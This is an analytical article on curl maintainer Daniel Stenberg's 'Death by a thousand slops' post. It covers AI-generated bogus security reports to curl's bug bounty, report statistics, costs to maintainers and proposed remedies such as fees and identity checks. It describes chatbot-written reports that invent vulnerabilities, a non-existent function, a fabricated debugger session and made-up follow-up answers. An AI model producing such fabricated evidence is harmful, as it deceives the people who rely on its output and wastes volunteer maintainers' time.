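# Daniel Stenberg's "Death by a thousand slops": AI-generated vulnerability reports and the curl bug bounty

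## The curl bug bounty and the reports Stenberg calls AI slop

On 14 July 2025, Daniel Stenberg, the founder and lead developer of the data-transfer tool curl, published a blog post titled *Death by a thousand slops*. He argues that worthless reports of security flaws, many of them written with AI, are wearing out the small team that has to read them. By his count, about 20% of the reports curl had received that year were "AI slop", and only about 5% of all reports had turned out to describe a genuine vulnerability, a flaw that an attacker could exploit.

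curl ran a bug bounty at the time, a programme that pays outsiders for reporting vulnerabilities, and Stenberg suspected that the money drew in much of the junk. He did not announce an end to it. "Maybe we need to drop the monetary reward?" he asked, and he proposed to spend the rest of 2025 thinking the matter over while the bounty ran on as before. (The project did stop paying, in January 2026.)

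### curl and the path of a security report

The origins of curl go back to November 1996. It consists of a command-line program and a library, libcurl, which other developers build into their products to send and fetch data over a network. Brockmeier (2026), in *Open source security in spite of AI*, reports Stenberg's estimate of up to 30 billion installations, in phones, cars, televisions, game consoles and online services. Stenberg (2026), in *Open Source Security in spite of AI*, told the audience at FOSDEM, an open source conference in Brussels, that the project has one full-time employee. The code is about 180,000 lines of C, a language that leaves memory management to the programmer, so a small mistake can let an attacker read or overwrite data. A serious flaw in curl could be present in almost every connected device, so the team puts other work aside when a security report comes in.

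Stenberg's *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025) describes how the curl project handled such a report in 2025. An outsider filed it on HackerOne, a commercial bug bounty platform, where only the reporter and curl's seven-person security team could see it. Somebody on the team usually replied within an hour. Several members then spent anywhere from hours to days on triage, which meant reading, checking and classifying the claim. They closed most reports quickly. If a report described an ordinary bug that didn't help an attacker, they moved the discussion to curl's public bug tracker. If it seemed to describe a real security problem, they questioned the reporter and tried to reproduce the fault.

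For the few reports it accepted, the team agreed on a severity (low, medium, high or critical) with the reporter and worked with them on a patch. The team added fixes for low and medium flaws to the public source code without mentioning security. It held back fixes for high and critical flaws until about 48 hours before the next release, to give attackers little time to study them. The team wrote an advisory, assigned the flaw a CVE number (the public identifier for a confirmed vulnerability), warned the makers of open source operating systems about a week ahead, and published everything on release day. Only then could the reporter claim a bounty. In October 2026 the project changed this process, and *Scrutinize our assessments* describes how it now handles low and medium flaws publicly on GitHub.

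### Six years of paying for flaws

Stenberg writes in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* that the first real curl bounty opened in April 2019, after a few "half-baked" attempts. The rewards were small and at first came from donations. In the first year, curl received 112 reports, found 6 real security problems and paid out 1,400 USD. Most of the other reports were rubbish but took no effort to reject, such as the many pointing out that anyone could edit curl's wiki.

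Later the Internet Bug Bounty, an outside programme that pays for flaws in open source software, took over the payments and gave the curl project 20% on top of each one. In *curl bug-bounty stats*, written about five and a half years into curl's bounty programme, Stenberg put the typical award at roughly 500 USD for a low-severity flaw, 2,500 for a medium one and almost 5,000 for a high one. Brockmeier gives the top award as 10,000 USD, for a critical flaw, though nobody had found one.

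Five people received 44 of the 69 rewards paid by then, including 25 that went to Harry Sintonen. Stenberg called the bounty "an absolute and undisputed success". By July 2025 it had led to 81 confirmed vulnerabilities and paid over 90,000 USD in awards, and he wrote that he had "previously considered it a success".

Some of the trouble was already visible on 2 January 2024, when Stenberg published *The I in LLM stands for intelligence*, his first post on AI and curl. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.) He wrote that bounties had always attracted "luck seekers" who ran a scanner over the code and submitted the output without reading it. Their reports had never been much trouble because they were easy to recognize as bad. Under the heading "Better crap is worse", he explained that a language model could make an unfounded claim look so plausible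 that a developer had to study the code to refute it.

Stenberg gave two examples. In the autumn of 2023, the day before curl was due to publish details of a high-severity flaw, a user reported that the secret code changes had already leaked. The claim was false, and the text mixed up details of older flaws. The user said openly that Google's chatbot Bard had helped, and the team closed the report with little effort. On 28 December 2023, the team received a report of a buffer overflow, in which a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for some data. The report was in good English and included a proposed fix, and its sender had a decent reputation score on HackerOne. Stenberg read the code three times in nineteen minutes without finding the overflow, then questioned the sender. He closed the report that afternoon after receiving several invented answers.

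### What counts as slop

Stenberg uses "AI slop" to mean AI-generated reports whose content is wrong, misleading or made up. In the January 2024 post, he saw nothing wrong with reporters using a chatbot to translate or polish what they want to say. He kept this distinction in October 2026, when he wrote in *ignore the slop* that he does not apply the word to AI-assisted reports that are accurate, "even if much too wordy".

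When Stenberg published the July post, though, he knew of no accurate AI-assisted report to curl. The first he knows of arrived four weeks later, on 11 August 2025. It came from Google's Big Sleep team, which uses an AI agent to search software for unknown flaws, and the flaw it described was assigned CVE-2025-9086.

The July post also complains of "human slop", a slightly misleading name. Stenberg says it differs from AI slop only in that "we cannot immediately tell that an AI made it", and he often suspects that one did. The distinction therefore depends on what the team can detect, and a reporter can turn AI slop into human slop by rewriting a chatbot's output in clumsier English. The two are hard to separate even in Stenberg's own examples. His FOSDEM slides, under the heading "Stupidity is not AI exclusive", list the complaint that curl can read local files through file:// addresses,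 which is what such addresses are for. A report making the same complaint appears on his later list of AI slop.

Stenberg judges whether AI wrote a report mostly by its style: excessive politeness, flawless English, capital letters on every word of a title, many bullet points, and great length. These signs can mislead. The buffer overflow case of December 2023 is second on his list, though he admitted that he did not know for sure whether a model had written the replies. But anyone can check in the code that the reported overflow did not exist.

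Two other kinds of failed report are not AI slop. One is the honest mistake, in which someone investigates the software and draws the wrong conclusion. Stenberg (2025), in *[Daniel's week] May 23, 2025*, his weekly email, sorted one week's reports into an AI slop report, a few that "were just wrong" and two genuine vulnerabilities. He offers no formal test for telling mistaken reports from slop, and good faith cannot serve as one, because he believes many people who send slop sincerely think they are helping.

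The other kind of report describes a real bug that is not a vulnerability. *This busy-loop is not a security issue* (2022) discusses one such bug, a loop that keeps a processor occupied to no purpose. Reporters who have spent days on a bug like this often dispute the verdict, and Stenberg conceded that the decision was often far from easy. These reports earn no bounty, but they give curl a bug to fix. They made up 92 of the first 477 reports under the bounty.

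### The HTTP/3 report

The July post ends with a list of 21 slop reports, the oldest from the autumn of 2023. Six have titles that mention a buffer overflow, a plausible claim about a program written in C. Stenberg keeps the list online under his username, bagder, as *AI slop security reports submitted to curl*. By late November 2025 it had grown to 36 reports. He leaves out several other reports that he considers highly suspicious.

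Stenberg has used number 15 as an illustration more often than any other report. In *HTTP/3 Stream Dependency Cycle Exploit*, the HackerOne user evilginx (2025) alleged a flaw in how curl 8.13.0 handles HTTP/3, the newest version of the web's transfer protocol, which carries several streams of data over one connection. Evilginx claimed that a malicious server could declare that streams 3 and 7 depended on each other, and that curl would follow the loop, corrupt its own memory and crash, or perhaps run the attacker's code. The report, dated 4 May 2025, had a severity of High.

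The report had everything a careful researcher would supply. It included a patch to make aioquic, a Python implementation of HTTP/3, send the circular dependency, along with the malicious server's code and a script to start the server and point curl at it. It also included a session in GDB, a debugger that can halt another program and inspect its memory. The user had apparently told GDB to halt at a function named `ngtcp2_http3_handle_priority_frame`, and the output showed curl crashing inside that function. One of the processor's registers held the value 41 repeated, which is the code for the letter A, and the malicious server sent long runs of that letter. To a reader familiar with such reports, this looks like proof that the attacker's data has reached the processor. The report ended with a rule for detecting the attack on a network.

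The function does not exist, though its name sounds right because ngtcp2 is a real library that curl can use for HTTP/3. The debugger session, the crash and the register contents were therefore invented too. Stenberg wrote in his slides, "Nothing in this report is real". The report also has smaller oddities. A comment in the server code gives the number of streams as 100, but the loop below it opens 50. The version-control system git computes file identifiers from a file's contents, so they should look random, but the two in the patch are 1a2b3c4 and d4e5f6a.

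The problems are easy to see once somebody spots the false function name, but it appears far into a long document, after pages of dull, competent-looking setup. Only someone who knows curl's code would notice it. Brockmeier quotes Stenberg as saying that he "wasted far too much time" on the report because he was still inexperienced with this type of report.

*AI Slop Is Polluting Bug Bounty Platforms with Fake Vulnerability Reports* (Gooding, 2025) summarises an analysis that Sintonen, the bounty's most successful hunter, published that week. According to Sintonen, when the team pressed for details, the reporter pointed to older or newer versions of the components and cited code revisions that did not exist either. Sintonen suspected deliberate fraud, aimed at organisations that would rather pay a bounty than hire an expert to check the claim. Gooding adds that the reporter then closed the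 report as "not applicable", which did not lower the account's reputation on HackerOne, and that curl made the whole exchange public.

### "I've had it"

The HTTP/3 report was the sixth piece of AI slop that curl had received in 2025, and heise online's *cURL maintainer* identifies a report about a non-existent function as the one that exhausted Stenberg's patience. Stenberg (2025) announced two measures on LinkedIn. Everyone who filed a security report on curl would have to state whether they had used an AI to find the problem or write the submission, and those who said yes could expect questions to prove that a thinking person was involved. The project would also instantly ban anyone whose report it judged to be AI slop. "We are effectively being DDoSed", he wrote, comparing the reports to a distributed denial-of-service attack, in which many machines overwhelm a server with traffic. He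 added that the project would charge these people for the wasted time if it could.

The post had 512,000 views by LinkedIn's count, and the technology press on both sides of the Atlantic covered it. A few days later Stenberg (2025), in *[Daniel's week] May 9, 2025*, broke down the 32 security reports received so far that year. Two were genuine, the later of them submitted on 23 January, ten were ordinary bugs, and six were AI slop. Stenberg noted that some of the other fourteen might also have come from an AI.

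Stenberg was calmer in the email than on LinkedIn, and he no longer blamed AI as such. He now said the problem was that a report takes very little effort to submit and a lot to dismiss. He said each one generally takes several hours of work, though the project did not track or measure the time.

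## What the post's figures show and what the reports cost

Between the start of the year and July, curl received about two security reports a week. In *Death by a thousand slops*, Stenberg wrote that about 20% of them were AI slop and that the team had confirmed about 5% as genuine vulnerabilities. He said the confirmed rate had "decreased significantly compared to previous years", but didn't give the earlier rate.

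Stenberg (2024) published the older figure on 9 October 2024 in *curl bug-bounty stats*, which covers the first 477 reports under the bounty. The team had confirmed 73 of them (15.4%) as vulnerabilities and classed 92 (19.4%) as ordinary bugs. Another 311 (65.3%) were neither, and one was still open. Going by these two posts, the confirmed rate had dropped from roughly one report in six or seven to one in twenty.

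### Three genuine reports or five

The percentages for 2025 rest on very few reports. Stenberg gives no counts in the July post, and the arithmetic in this section is his only where the text says so. Two reports a week for the roughly 27 weeks from 1 January to early July makes about 54 reports, of which about 11 were AI slop and 3 were genuine. His own tally in early May showed similar proportions, with 6 slop reports and 2 genuine ones out of 32.

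Readers can check the slop figure against the list at the end of the post, because HackerOne's report numbers rise over time. Stenberg (2025) dates one genuine report to 30 December 2024, and curl's *netrc and default credential leak* (2025) gives its number as 2917232. Thirteen of the 21 slop reports on the list have higher numbers, so they date from 2025. Thirteen out of 54 is 24%, which is close to the post's "about 20%".

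The 5% figure looks too low. curl's security advisories give the date each flaw was reported, and five of those dates fall between New Year and the post. Two reports arrived on 22 and 23 January, according to an advisory by Stenberg (2025) and curl's *CVE-2025-0725* (2025). No genuine report followed for almost four months. Then Hiroki Kurosawa reported two flaws on 17 and 19 May, according to curl's *QUIC certificate check skip with wolfSSL* (2025) and *No QUIC certificate pinning with wolfSSL* (2025). A user called z2_ reported the fifth on 30 May, according to a separate advisory by Stenberg (2025).

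Five out of 54 is about 9%. Five genuine reports would be 5% only if curl had received 100 reports, or nearly four a week. Stenberg seems to have known of all five when he wrote the post. In late April, writing as bagder (2025), he counted 78 confirmed vulnerabilities, and the three from May bring that to the 81 he gives in July. Perhaps he reused an older percentage, since the figure in May was 2 out of 32, or 6%.

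In July 2025, Stenberg's figures didn't yet prove that the confirmed rate had fallen below its long-run average, because numbers this small vary a good deal by chance. If every report still had a 15.4% chance of being genuine, 54 reports would contain about eight genuine ones on average. Chance alone would produce three or fewer about one time in forty, so a count that low would be good evidence of a decline. Five or fewer would occur about one time in seven, so a count of five would be only weak evidence.

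### The yearly counts

The figures for the whole of 2025 settle that question. The 25 January 2026 version of curl's *Project status dashboard* has a row of HackerOne counts for each year. The columns have no labels, but they appear to show reports, confirmed vulnerabilities and AI slop, in that order. The percentages below come from those counts.

| Year | Reports | Confirmed | AI slop | Confirmed rate |
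|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 (from April) | 97 | 5 | – | 5% |
| 2020 | 60 | 6 | – | 10% |
| 2021 | 74 | 13 | – | 18% |
| 2022 | 81 | 23 | – | 28% |
| 2023 | 102 | 18 | 2 | 18% |
| 2024 | 86 | 11 | 6 | 13% |
| 2025 | 181 | 12 | 37 | 7% |

At the old average, 181 reports would have contained about 28 genuine ones. The team confirmed 12, and chance no longer plausibly explains the difference. The year's rate of about 6.6% was still higher than Stenberg later claimed in *The end of the curl bug-bounty*, where he wrote that it had fallen "below 5%".

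The 15.4% average combines a first year as poor as 2025 with a peak of 28% in 2022, so the rate did not drop suddenly from a stable level. After the peak, it fell for two reasons. Between 2022 and 2024, genuine reports fell from 23 to 11 while the total hardly changed. In 2025, the total doubled while genuine reports stayed level. Most of the decline in genuine reports therefore came before AI slop was common, as the team identified only eight slop reports in 2023 and 2024 combined.

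Most of the doubling came after the July post. At that time curl was receiving two reports a week, or about 104 a year, close to the 102 it received in 2023. The number of reports was therefore not yet unusual when Stenberg described the team as close to drowning. In September he put the recent rate at three to four a week, and the year's total implies an average of about five a week from early July through December.

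### Why slop alone does not account for the fall

Even if curl had deleted every report it recognised as AI slop before anyone read it, the share of genuine reports would not have returned to 15%. By the post's percentages, 80 of every 100 reports would remain, and the 5 genuine ones would make up about 6% of them. Using the count of five genuine reports out of 54, the share would rise from 9% to 12%. For the whole of 2025, it would rise from 7% to 8%. Something else must therefore have lowered the quality of the reports or raised the number of bad ones.

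Stenberg (2025) posted a graph of the yearly counts on Mastodon, a social network, commenting that the number of reports was "going through the roof, while the quality is going through the floor". In December 2025, a user called Clemens replied that the trend stays the same after subtracting the 35 likely slop reports, and asked whether Stenberg was undercounting slop or the surge had other causes. Stenberg answered that slop is very hard to assess. He suspected that many people were misled by an AI and then wrote up the finding in their own words, which hid the AI's role, but he called this "just one theory".

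That theory explains the whole gap only if there was a lot of hidden slop. At a rate of 15.4%, 12 genuine reports would imply a total of about 78. curl received 181, so the other 103 would have to be surplus junk. The team labelled 37 as slop, which leaves 66 reports that were AI-generated without anyone being able to prove it, or almost two for every one the team caught. That isn't absurd, since reporters have good reason to hide their use of a chatbot from a project that bans people for slop. But outsiders can't check the number, and the calculation assumes that 15.4% is the normal rate, which the table gives little reason to believe.

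In January 2026 Stenberg offered two more explanations. One was "humans doing worse than ever", which he listed separately from AI slop. He gave no measurement of this, and in the same post he presumed that AI had misled the people who sent the poor reports that weren't obvious slop. If so, hidden AI use and worse human reports are largely the same thing. People also send bad reports without chatbots, since 92 of the 97 reports from 2019 failed.

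Kurosawa and z2_, both among the bounty's five most successful hunters in October 2024, reported four of the five genuine vulnerabilities found in early 2025. Everybody else together sent in about 50 reports and found one. The experienced researchers were still taking part, and the decline came from the other reporters. HackerOne later found that other open source bounties saw no such growth, which is also evidence that AI was not the whole explanation, since anyone could have used the same chatbots on those projects.

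Stenberg also suggests that researchers had found the easy flaws in the first five years. This fits 2022 to 2024 well. He wrote in October 2024 that it was "pretty hard to find a security problem in curl these days", and that the flaws people did find were less severe than before. But a shortage of easy flaws cannot explain why the number of reports doubled in 2025. Curl had not run out of flaws either, since Stenberg (2026), in *High-Quality Chaos*, put the confirmed rate back at 15–16% that spring, with many more reports coming in.

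The most likely explanation combines these causes. Flaws that a person could find with moderate effort became scarcer after 2022, and then many weak reports arrived in 2025. Some were recognisably AI-generated, and so were an unknown share of the others. Any estimate of that share relies on the judgement of the seven people who had to deal with the reports and were tired of them, and who also decide what counts as a vulnerability. Outsiders can check individual decisions because curl was publishing its closed HackerOne reports, but nobody has independently relabelled the whole set.

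### What one report costs

Stenberg's time figures are less exact than his other figures because the project didn't track time. In the July post, he estimates that every report engages three or four of the seven team members, each "perhaps for 30 minutes, sometimes up to an hour or three". By that estimate, a report takes between 1.5 person-hours (three people for half an hour) and 12 person-hours (four people for three hours).

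| Reports in a week | Low estimate | One hour each | High estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 person-hours | 3.5 | 12 |
| 2 (average for early 2025) | 3 | 7 | 24 |
| 8 (the week before the post) | 12 | 28 | 96 |

The time the team spent on reports in an ordinary week was probably at or below the figure in the middle column, which assumes 3.5 people per report. To reach the 96 hours in the last row, four people would have to spend the full three hours on each of eight reports. Stenberg says a report takes that long only "sometimes", and the team closed most of them quickly. Eight reports was also four times the weekly average for the year so far.

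Not all of this time was wasted, because the estimate covers every report, including the genuine ones and those that describe an ordinary bug, which made up 10 of the first 32 that year. The reports that Stenberg calls AI slop arrived once every two and a half weeks and took the whole team between half an hour and five hours a week on average. Both figures are modest for a project as important as curl.

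The figures look worse for a single volunteer. Stenberg works on curl full time and writes that after wasting three hours he still has time for other things, but his colleagues "might only have three hours per week for curl". If the work is spread evenly, each member takes part in about half of all reports. In a week with two reports, a volunteer takes part in one, which takes half an hour, or a sixth of their time. In a week with eight, they take part in four, which take two of their three hours even if nobody spends more than 30 minutes on any report. A single three-hour report takes all of the volunteer's time for the week, so other curl work, such as fixing a bug or reviewing code, has to wait until the following week.

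### Cheap to write, slow to check

In the bounty's first year, 5% of reports were confirmed, the same rate that alarmed Stenberg in 2025. Yet Stenberg (2020), in *curl's bug bounty one year in*, was pleased with how the year had gone and planned to raise the rewards.

The difference lies in how long a bad report takes to reject. By Stenberg's rough estimate, the team quickly dismissed about 80% of the first year's 112 reports as "out of policy". These reports concerned things the bounty openly excluded, such as the setup of the project's website or email, and rejecting them required no knowledge of curl's code. In October 2024 Stenberg still wrote that a large share of rubbish was usually not a problem, because the team could dismiss it with "just a few minutes work". At five minutes each, the first year's 90 or so out-of-policy reports would have taken less than eight hours. The 54 reports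 of early 2025 took at least 81 person-hours by the low estimate above, and they arrived in half the time.

A polished report takes longer to reject, as Stenberg had warned in January 2024, because it makes a specific claim about specific code, and somebody has to establish that the fault isn't there. That can mean reading up on a protocol, following the code, building curl in the right configuration, running the reporter's script, and questioning a reporter who may pass the questions straight to a chatbot. The invented debugger session in the HTTP/3 report from May 2025 is an extreme case, because evidence of that kind would normally settle the question.

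Before language models, writing a convincing report also took a lot of work. Stenberg told his FOSDEM audience in 2026 that this friction had kept the two sides roughly in balance, since people spent time finding something to report and maintainers then spent time assessing it. Now someone can ask a chatbot to find a security problem and make it sound horrible with almost no effort, while maintainers still assess reports as slowly as ever. Lars Marowsky-Brée, who reads security mail for other projects, described a similar case in reply to Stenberg's December post and called the situation "asymmetric warfare". Someone had sent several pages with screenshots and traces to show that a monitoring dashboard was leaking confidential data, and had asked for a bounty, but the dashboard was meant to be public.

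curl's team could save time by reading less carefully, but it would then risk missing a real flaw. Kurosawa's report of 17 May 2025 shows how easily that could happen. It arrived less than two weeks after the fake HTTP/3 report and also concerned HTTP/3. In some builds, curl skipped the check of a server's certificate when the user gave the server's numeric address instead of its name, so it would not notice an impostor. The flaw was real, and the team released a fix eleven days later. A team that had learned from the fake to wave away alarming claims about HTTP/3 might have left it in place.

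Because the team treats every report as possibly real, it has to put up with the people who send them. HackerOne lowers a user's reputation when a project closes a report as "not applicable", but not when it closes one as "informative". Stenberg noted in 2024 that this gives some reporters a reason to keep arguing after the team has decided. In the July post he mentions "the emotional toll it takes to deal with these mind-numbing stupidities", and six months later he wrote that the endless slop was "hampering our will to live". He increasingly felt that many reporters were acting in bad faith, and that they twisted whatever they found into a critical vulnerability and argued for it at great length but rarely helped write a fix.

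No hourly estimate measures this, and the evidence for it is mostly Stenberg's own account. He did ask his colleagues to comment on the reports and back him up, so that the team would act correctly in each case. One of them, Stefan Eissing, quoted "The only winning move is not to play" from the film *WarGames* in reply to the December graph.

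## The remedies Stenberg weighed

The curl team could not safely skim reports to save time, so Stenberg looked for ways to make people send fewer bad ones. In *Death by a thousand slops* he considered lower reputation scores and bans, better tools from HackerOne, a fee for each report, and an end to the rewards. He thought scores and bans had already failed, and he had doubts about the rest.

### Reputation, bans and public shaming

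HackerOne deducts reputation points for bad reports, but this deters only people who have a reputation to lose. Someone who joined last week can send a chatbot's output to curl, lose some points, abandon the account and open another. Bans fail in the same way, and Stenberg called them "a rather toothless threat". Even if one such user left for good, he wrote, "there are a thousand more".

A project can also refuse reports from people with a poor record. HackerOne's *Signal Requirements* explains how a project sets a minimum Signal, a score based on a person's reports over the past 365 days. According to HackerOne's *Restricted from Submissions*, people below the minimum get three trial reports, followed by a pause of up to 90 days. The trial reports let newcomers take part, but they also let anyone who opens a new account send slop three more times.

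To close that gap, a project has to turn newcomers away. Node.js' *New HackerOne Signal Requirement for Vulnerability Reports* (2026) describes how the team behind Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside the browser, ended up doing so. The team received over 30 reports between 15 December and 15 January and began requiring a Signal of 1.0. On 19 February it stopped taking HackerOne reports from new researchers without a score, who now have to contact the team through a chat service.

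Such a rule could have made curl miss real findings. By October 2024, 22 people outside the top five had earned 25 of the bounty's 69 rewards, although some of them probably had good records from other projects. A good record also doesn't guarantee a good report. The New Stack's *Curl Fights a Flood of AI-Generated Bug Reports From HackerOne* (2025) mentions that the sender of the fake HTTP/3 report had apparently earned over 1,900 USD from other organisations, including Adobe and Starbucks.

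The compulsory question about AI use, which curl introduced in May 2025, did little better. Stenberg told his FOSDEM audience that it worked for three or four reports, and then people stopped admitting to AI use. They had an incentive to deny it, since only a "yes" led to further questions.

He also tried public shaming, which he said worked to some degree but not enough. *Vulnerability management and Open Source* (Solar Designer, 2026) reproduced the notice that curl posts for people who want to report a flaw. In it, the team threatens to "ban you and ridicule you in public" for wasting its time on "crap reports". Ridicule has little effect on someone using a disposable pseudonym, and it can frighten off people with useful reports. One reader of the July post was once scolded for reporting a flaw in an office program. The developers quietly fixed the flaw almost a decade later, and the reader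 now seldom reports anything.

### What HackerOne could do

Stenberg said in July that he didn't know exactly how HackerOne should change, but that curl needed "more tools and knobs to tweak" to stay. *Open source project curl is sick of users submitting “AI slop” vulnerabilities* (Purdy, 2025) reports that he had already asked for "something stronger" in May. Alex Rice, a co-founder of HackerOne, answered that the company treats reports of "hallucinated vulnerabilities" as spam. But he also said that AI was improving reports overall, especially those by people who speak English as a second language. He told The New Stack that HackerOne had not found widespread evidence of hallucinated reports. Both men could have been right, because Rice was describing the whole platform and Stenberg a single project.

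Patrick Monnerat, one of the five most successful hunters under curl's bounty, thought HackerOne was part of the problem. On the day of the July post, Monnerat (2025), in *rethink the bug-bounty*, suggested leaving the platform and going back to a private mailing list because HackerOne "advertises the project bounties too much". Stenberg (2025), in *rethink the bug-bounty*, replied that evening that the team had agreed to wait a few months. He saw no point in staying on HackerOne if curl stopped paying. He preferred GitHub to a mailing list, partly because people dislike email and filtering spam on the list was already annoying.

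In early 2026, Stenberg listed more specific features he wanted from any reporting system in *curl security moves again* (Stenberg, 2026), including a way to ban abusive users, limits on how often someone can report, a minimum account age, and a tag for AI slop so that the team could count it. A minimum account age would stop banned users from returning immediately with a new account, though they could open several in advance.

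HackerOne later adopted a stricter check. Between July and September 2026, it began to require proof of identity from anyone reporting to a bounty programme, according to the company's own account, *Navigating the AI Wave* (Lee, 2026). Bugcrowd, a rival platform, describes a similar rule in *Verifying Your Identity* and blames "newly created or rotating accounts" for many low-quality reports. Stenberg made the same complaint in July 2025. Bans are much harder to evade when a new account requires proof of identity. But the check also excludes some honest researchers, because applicants must be at least 18 and renew their verification every year (Cyber Security News, *HackerOne Requires ID Verification for Bug Bounty Program Submissions*). Programmes that pay nothing are exempt, and curl had stopped paying bounties by the time HackerOne introduced the rule.

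HackerOne also uses AI agents to close clearly bad reports. Lee writes that the agents handle close to half of all reports, and that a person reviews the decision if the reporter objects. Jim Clover, a consultant, had proposed something similar in May 2025 after ChatGPT correctly judged the fake HTTP/3 report unsound. Seth Larson, who works on security for the Python language, opposed the idea because it would mean even more use of generative AI.

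Lee's timeline labels January 2026 the "human-only submission era" and dates the start of AI-driven volume to February. But curl had already counted 45 AI slop reports on the same platform by the end of 2025. If HackerOne saw the period that way at the time, that would help explain why Stenberg got so little help. Another co-founder, Michiel Prins, told The Stack that projects could limit AI-generated reports without ending bounties, but that open source projects may find this harder because of their open principles and limited resources.

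### Why reporters don't check their findings

The problem of unchecked reports is older than chatbots. In 2016, Laszka, Zhao and Grossklags, in *Banishing Misaligned Incentives for Validating Reports in Bug-Bounty Platforms*, built an economic model of it. A reporter spends *t* hours looking for possible flaws and finds *D(t)* of them, of which a fraction *Φ* are real. The reporter can then spend *v* hours checking the findings and discard the false ones. Each valid report earns an average bounty *b*, and an hour of the reporter's time is worth *W*. The reporter's gain is therefore:

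*U = b × Φ × D(t) − W × (t + v)*

The first part is the money from valid reports, and the second is the cost of the time. Checking time appears only in the second part. A reporter who sends in every finding gets paid for all the real flaws among them, and checking does not add any. So if the project has no rule against invalid reports, the reporter's best choice is to do no checking (*v* = 0), and the project has to process every false report.

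The same formula helps explain why chatbots made the problem worse. In the model, hunting is worthwhile if the bounties expected from an hour's work exceed the value of that time. Suppose a chatbot produces ten claims an hour and its user gives each a 1% chance of earning 1,110 USD. The user then expects 111 USD an hour, even though 99 claims in 100 are false.

Laszka and colleagues compared several ways to encourage reporters to check their reports before sending them. A project can require a minimum share of each person's reports to be valid, limit how many reports a person sends, or deduct money for each invalid one. With a deduction, reporters can save money by checking. In a simulation with two kinds of reporters, one better at checking than the other, the best version of the accuracy rule improved the project's result by 31%, the limit on reports by 13% and the deduction by 52%. These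 percentages depend on invented values for skill and costs, so they are weak evidence of what curl could have gained.

The trade-off matters more for curl. Strict rules keep out some people who would have sent valid reports and force others to check excessively. If bounties are low, the rules can drive people away altogether. In the model, anyone who checks a finding also reaches the right answer, which poorly describes someone who asks a chatbot whether its own claim is true.

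### Charging for a report

A submission fee that the project keeps when a report fails works much like the deduction in the model. Laszka and colleagues trace the idea to Stuart Schechter, who proposed in 2002 that testers pay the cost of processing their reports. They thought nobody had put this into practice because it would keep many people from reporting.

The flood of AI slop revived the idea. In May 2025, Tobias Heldt, co-founder of a security company, suggested "Security Report Bonds", small deposits that reporters would get back if their reports met a basic standard. Stenberg replied that this "could be a workable model" and suggested that companies like HackerOne might take the lead. Readers of *Death by a thousand slops* proposed fees of 1 to 25 USD, and someone responding to Slashdot's *Curl Creator Mulls Nixing Bug Bounty Awards To Stop AI Slop* (2025) suggested 50 USD. In *Bug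 Bounty Submissions Should Require Deposits*, Cohen argued for about 100 USD to discourage reports that are probably wrong but cost nothing to send.

This rough estimate of the necessary fee is neither Stenberg's nor Laszka and colleagues'. By July 2025, curl's bounty had paid an average of about 1,110 USD per vulnerability. Suppose curl refunds the fee only for valid reports. A reporter who expects to succeed with probability *p* then has an expected gain of *p* × 1,110 USD and an expected loss of (1 − *p*) times the fee. The two are equal when the fee is 1,110 × *p* / (1 − *p*) USD.

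| Chance of success the reporter expects | Fee above which reporting doesn't pay |
|---|---|
| 1% | 11 USD |
| 5% | 58 USD |
| 15% | 196 USD |
| 50% | 1,110 USD |

A 25 USD fee would therefore deter anyone who expected less than about a 2% chance of a bounty, and Cohen's 100 USD fee would deter anyone who expected less than about 8%. By this arithmetic, a 1 USD fee would deter almost nobody, though having to enter card details might. The calculation leaves out the reporter's time and any dislike of gambling, both of which would make a fee more effective.

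It also assumes that reporters have the average award in mind. Stenberg suspected that many were hoping for the 10,000 USD award for a critical flaw, and said this was why "every report is labeled critical". Someone who thinks they have a 1% chance of winning that sum would pay up to 101 USD to try.

Whether a fee deters reporters depends on how likely they think they are to succeed. Stenberg wrote that many of them "seem to genuinely think they help out" because the marketing of AI has tricked them. Someone misled by a chatbot into expecting a 50% chance of success would not be deterred by any fee that supporters have proposed. One reader pointed out that losing the money might teach them something, so a fee could stop people from sending a second bad report. But if a thousand people each send one bad report, the team still has to read them all.

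A fee is also hardest to justify for people who don't want a reward. They lose the money if their report is wrong and can at best get it back. An engineer who stumbles on a real flaw at work might not bother to report it. This supports Stenberg's objection in July that charging was "a rather hostile way" for a project that tries to be as open as possible. He added that neither curl nor HackerOne had a system for collecting fees, and that "managing money is painful". In *The end of the curl bug-bounty* he also wrote that international payments are complicated, that disputed charges and refunds make extra work, and that a fee would keep out some people with genuine findings. He didn't rule out a fee in the future.

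Supporters had a good answer to the objection about openness. One reader suggested a checkbox for reporters who want a bounty. Only reporters who ticked it and had no earlier valid report would pay, so anyone could still report a flaw for free. However, sincere but misled reporters could also use the free route.

Other supporters wanted to refund the fee for honest mistakes. This is kinder, but the team would have to decide who had been honest, and reporters who already argue about reputation points would surely argue about money. Cohen foresaw this and suggested that the project could have full discretion over refunds. He also admitted that scammers could set up fake bounty programmes to collect the fees.

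In a Hacker News discussion posted by jnord in January 2026, people also worried that a company that keeps reporting fees has a reason to reject valid reports, and asked who would hold the money if a developer took months to answer. One participant replied that curl would run such a scheme in good faith and quickly earn researchers' trust, even if a bank would not. Another feared that researchers would sell flaws elsewhere instead of paying to report them, but a former organiser of a bounty programme said that preventing such sales had never been one of its aims.

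None of these replies removes the administrative work. A platform could do that work, as Stenberg suggested in May 2025, but a project with one full-time employee had good reason not to build its own payment system.

### Ending the rewards

Stenberg expected that stopping bounty payments would make curl "much less interesting" to people who send random AI queries hoping to earn money. He also expected to lose some skilled professionals, and wondered whether that was "a hit we can/must take".

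It was a real sacrifice. Two months earlier, when somebody on LinkedIn proposed replacing bounties with full-time staff, Stenberg pointed out that curl had got 78 confirmed vulnerabilities for 86,000 USD. "No professional would come even close to that cost/performance ratio", he wrote. The project wouldn't save this money by ending the bounty either, since the Internet Bug Bounty was paying the awards. (That funding proved less secure than it looked. Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research* reports that the programme later stopped accepting new submissions.)

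Evidence from Google suggests that the best researchers respond to money. In *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (2025), Wang, Banchio and colleagues studied Google's bug bounty programme after it raised rewards in July 2024, by up to 200% for the most serious flaws. The programme received about 13 more bugs a month, an increase of roughly 37%, though the evidence that the higher rewards caused this overall increase was inconclusive. The effect was clearer for high-value bugs. Experienced researchers shifted their attention to these bugs, and a few very productive newcomers joined.

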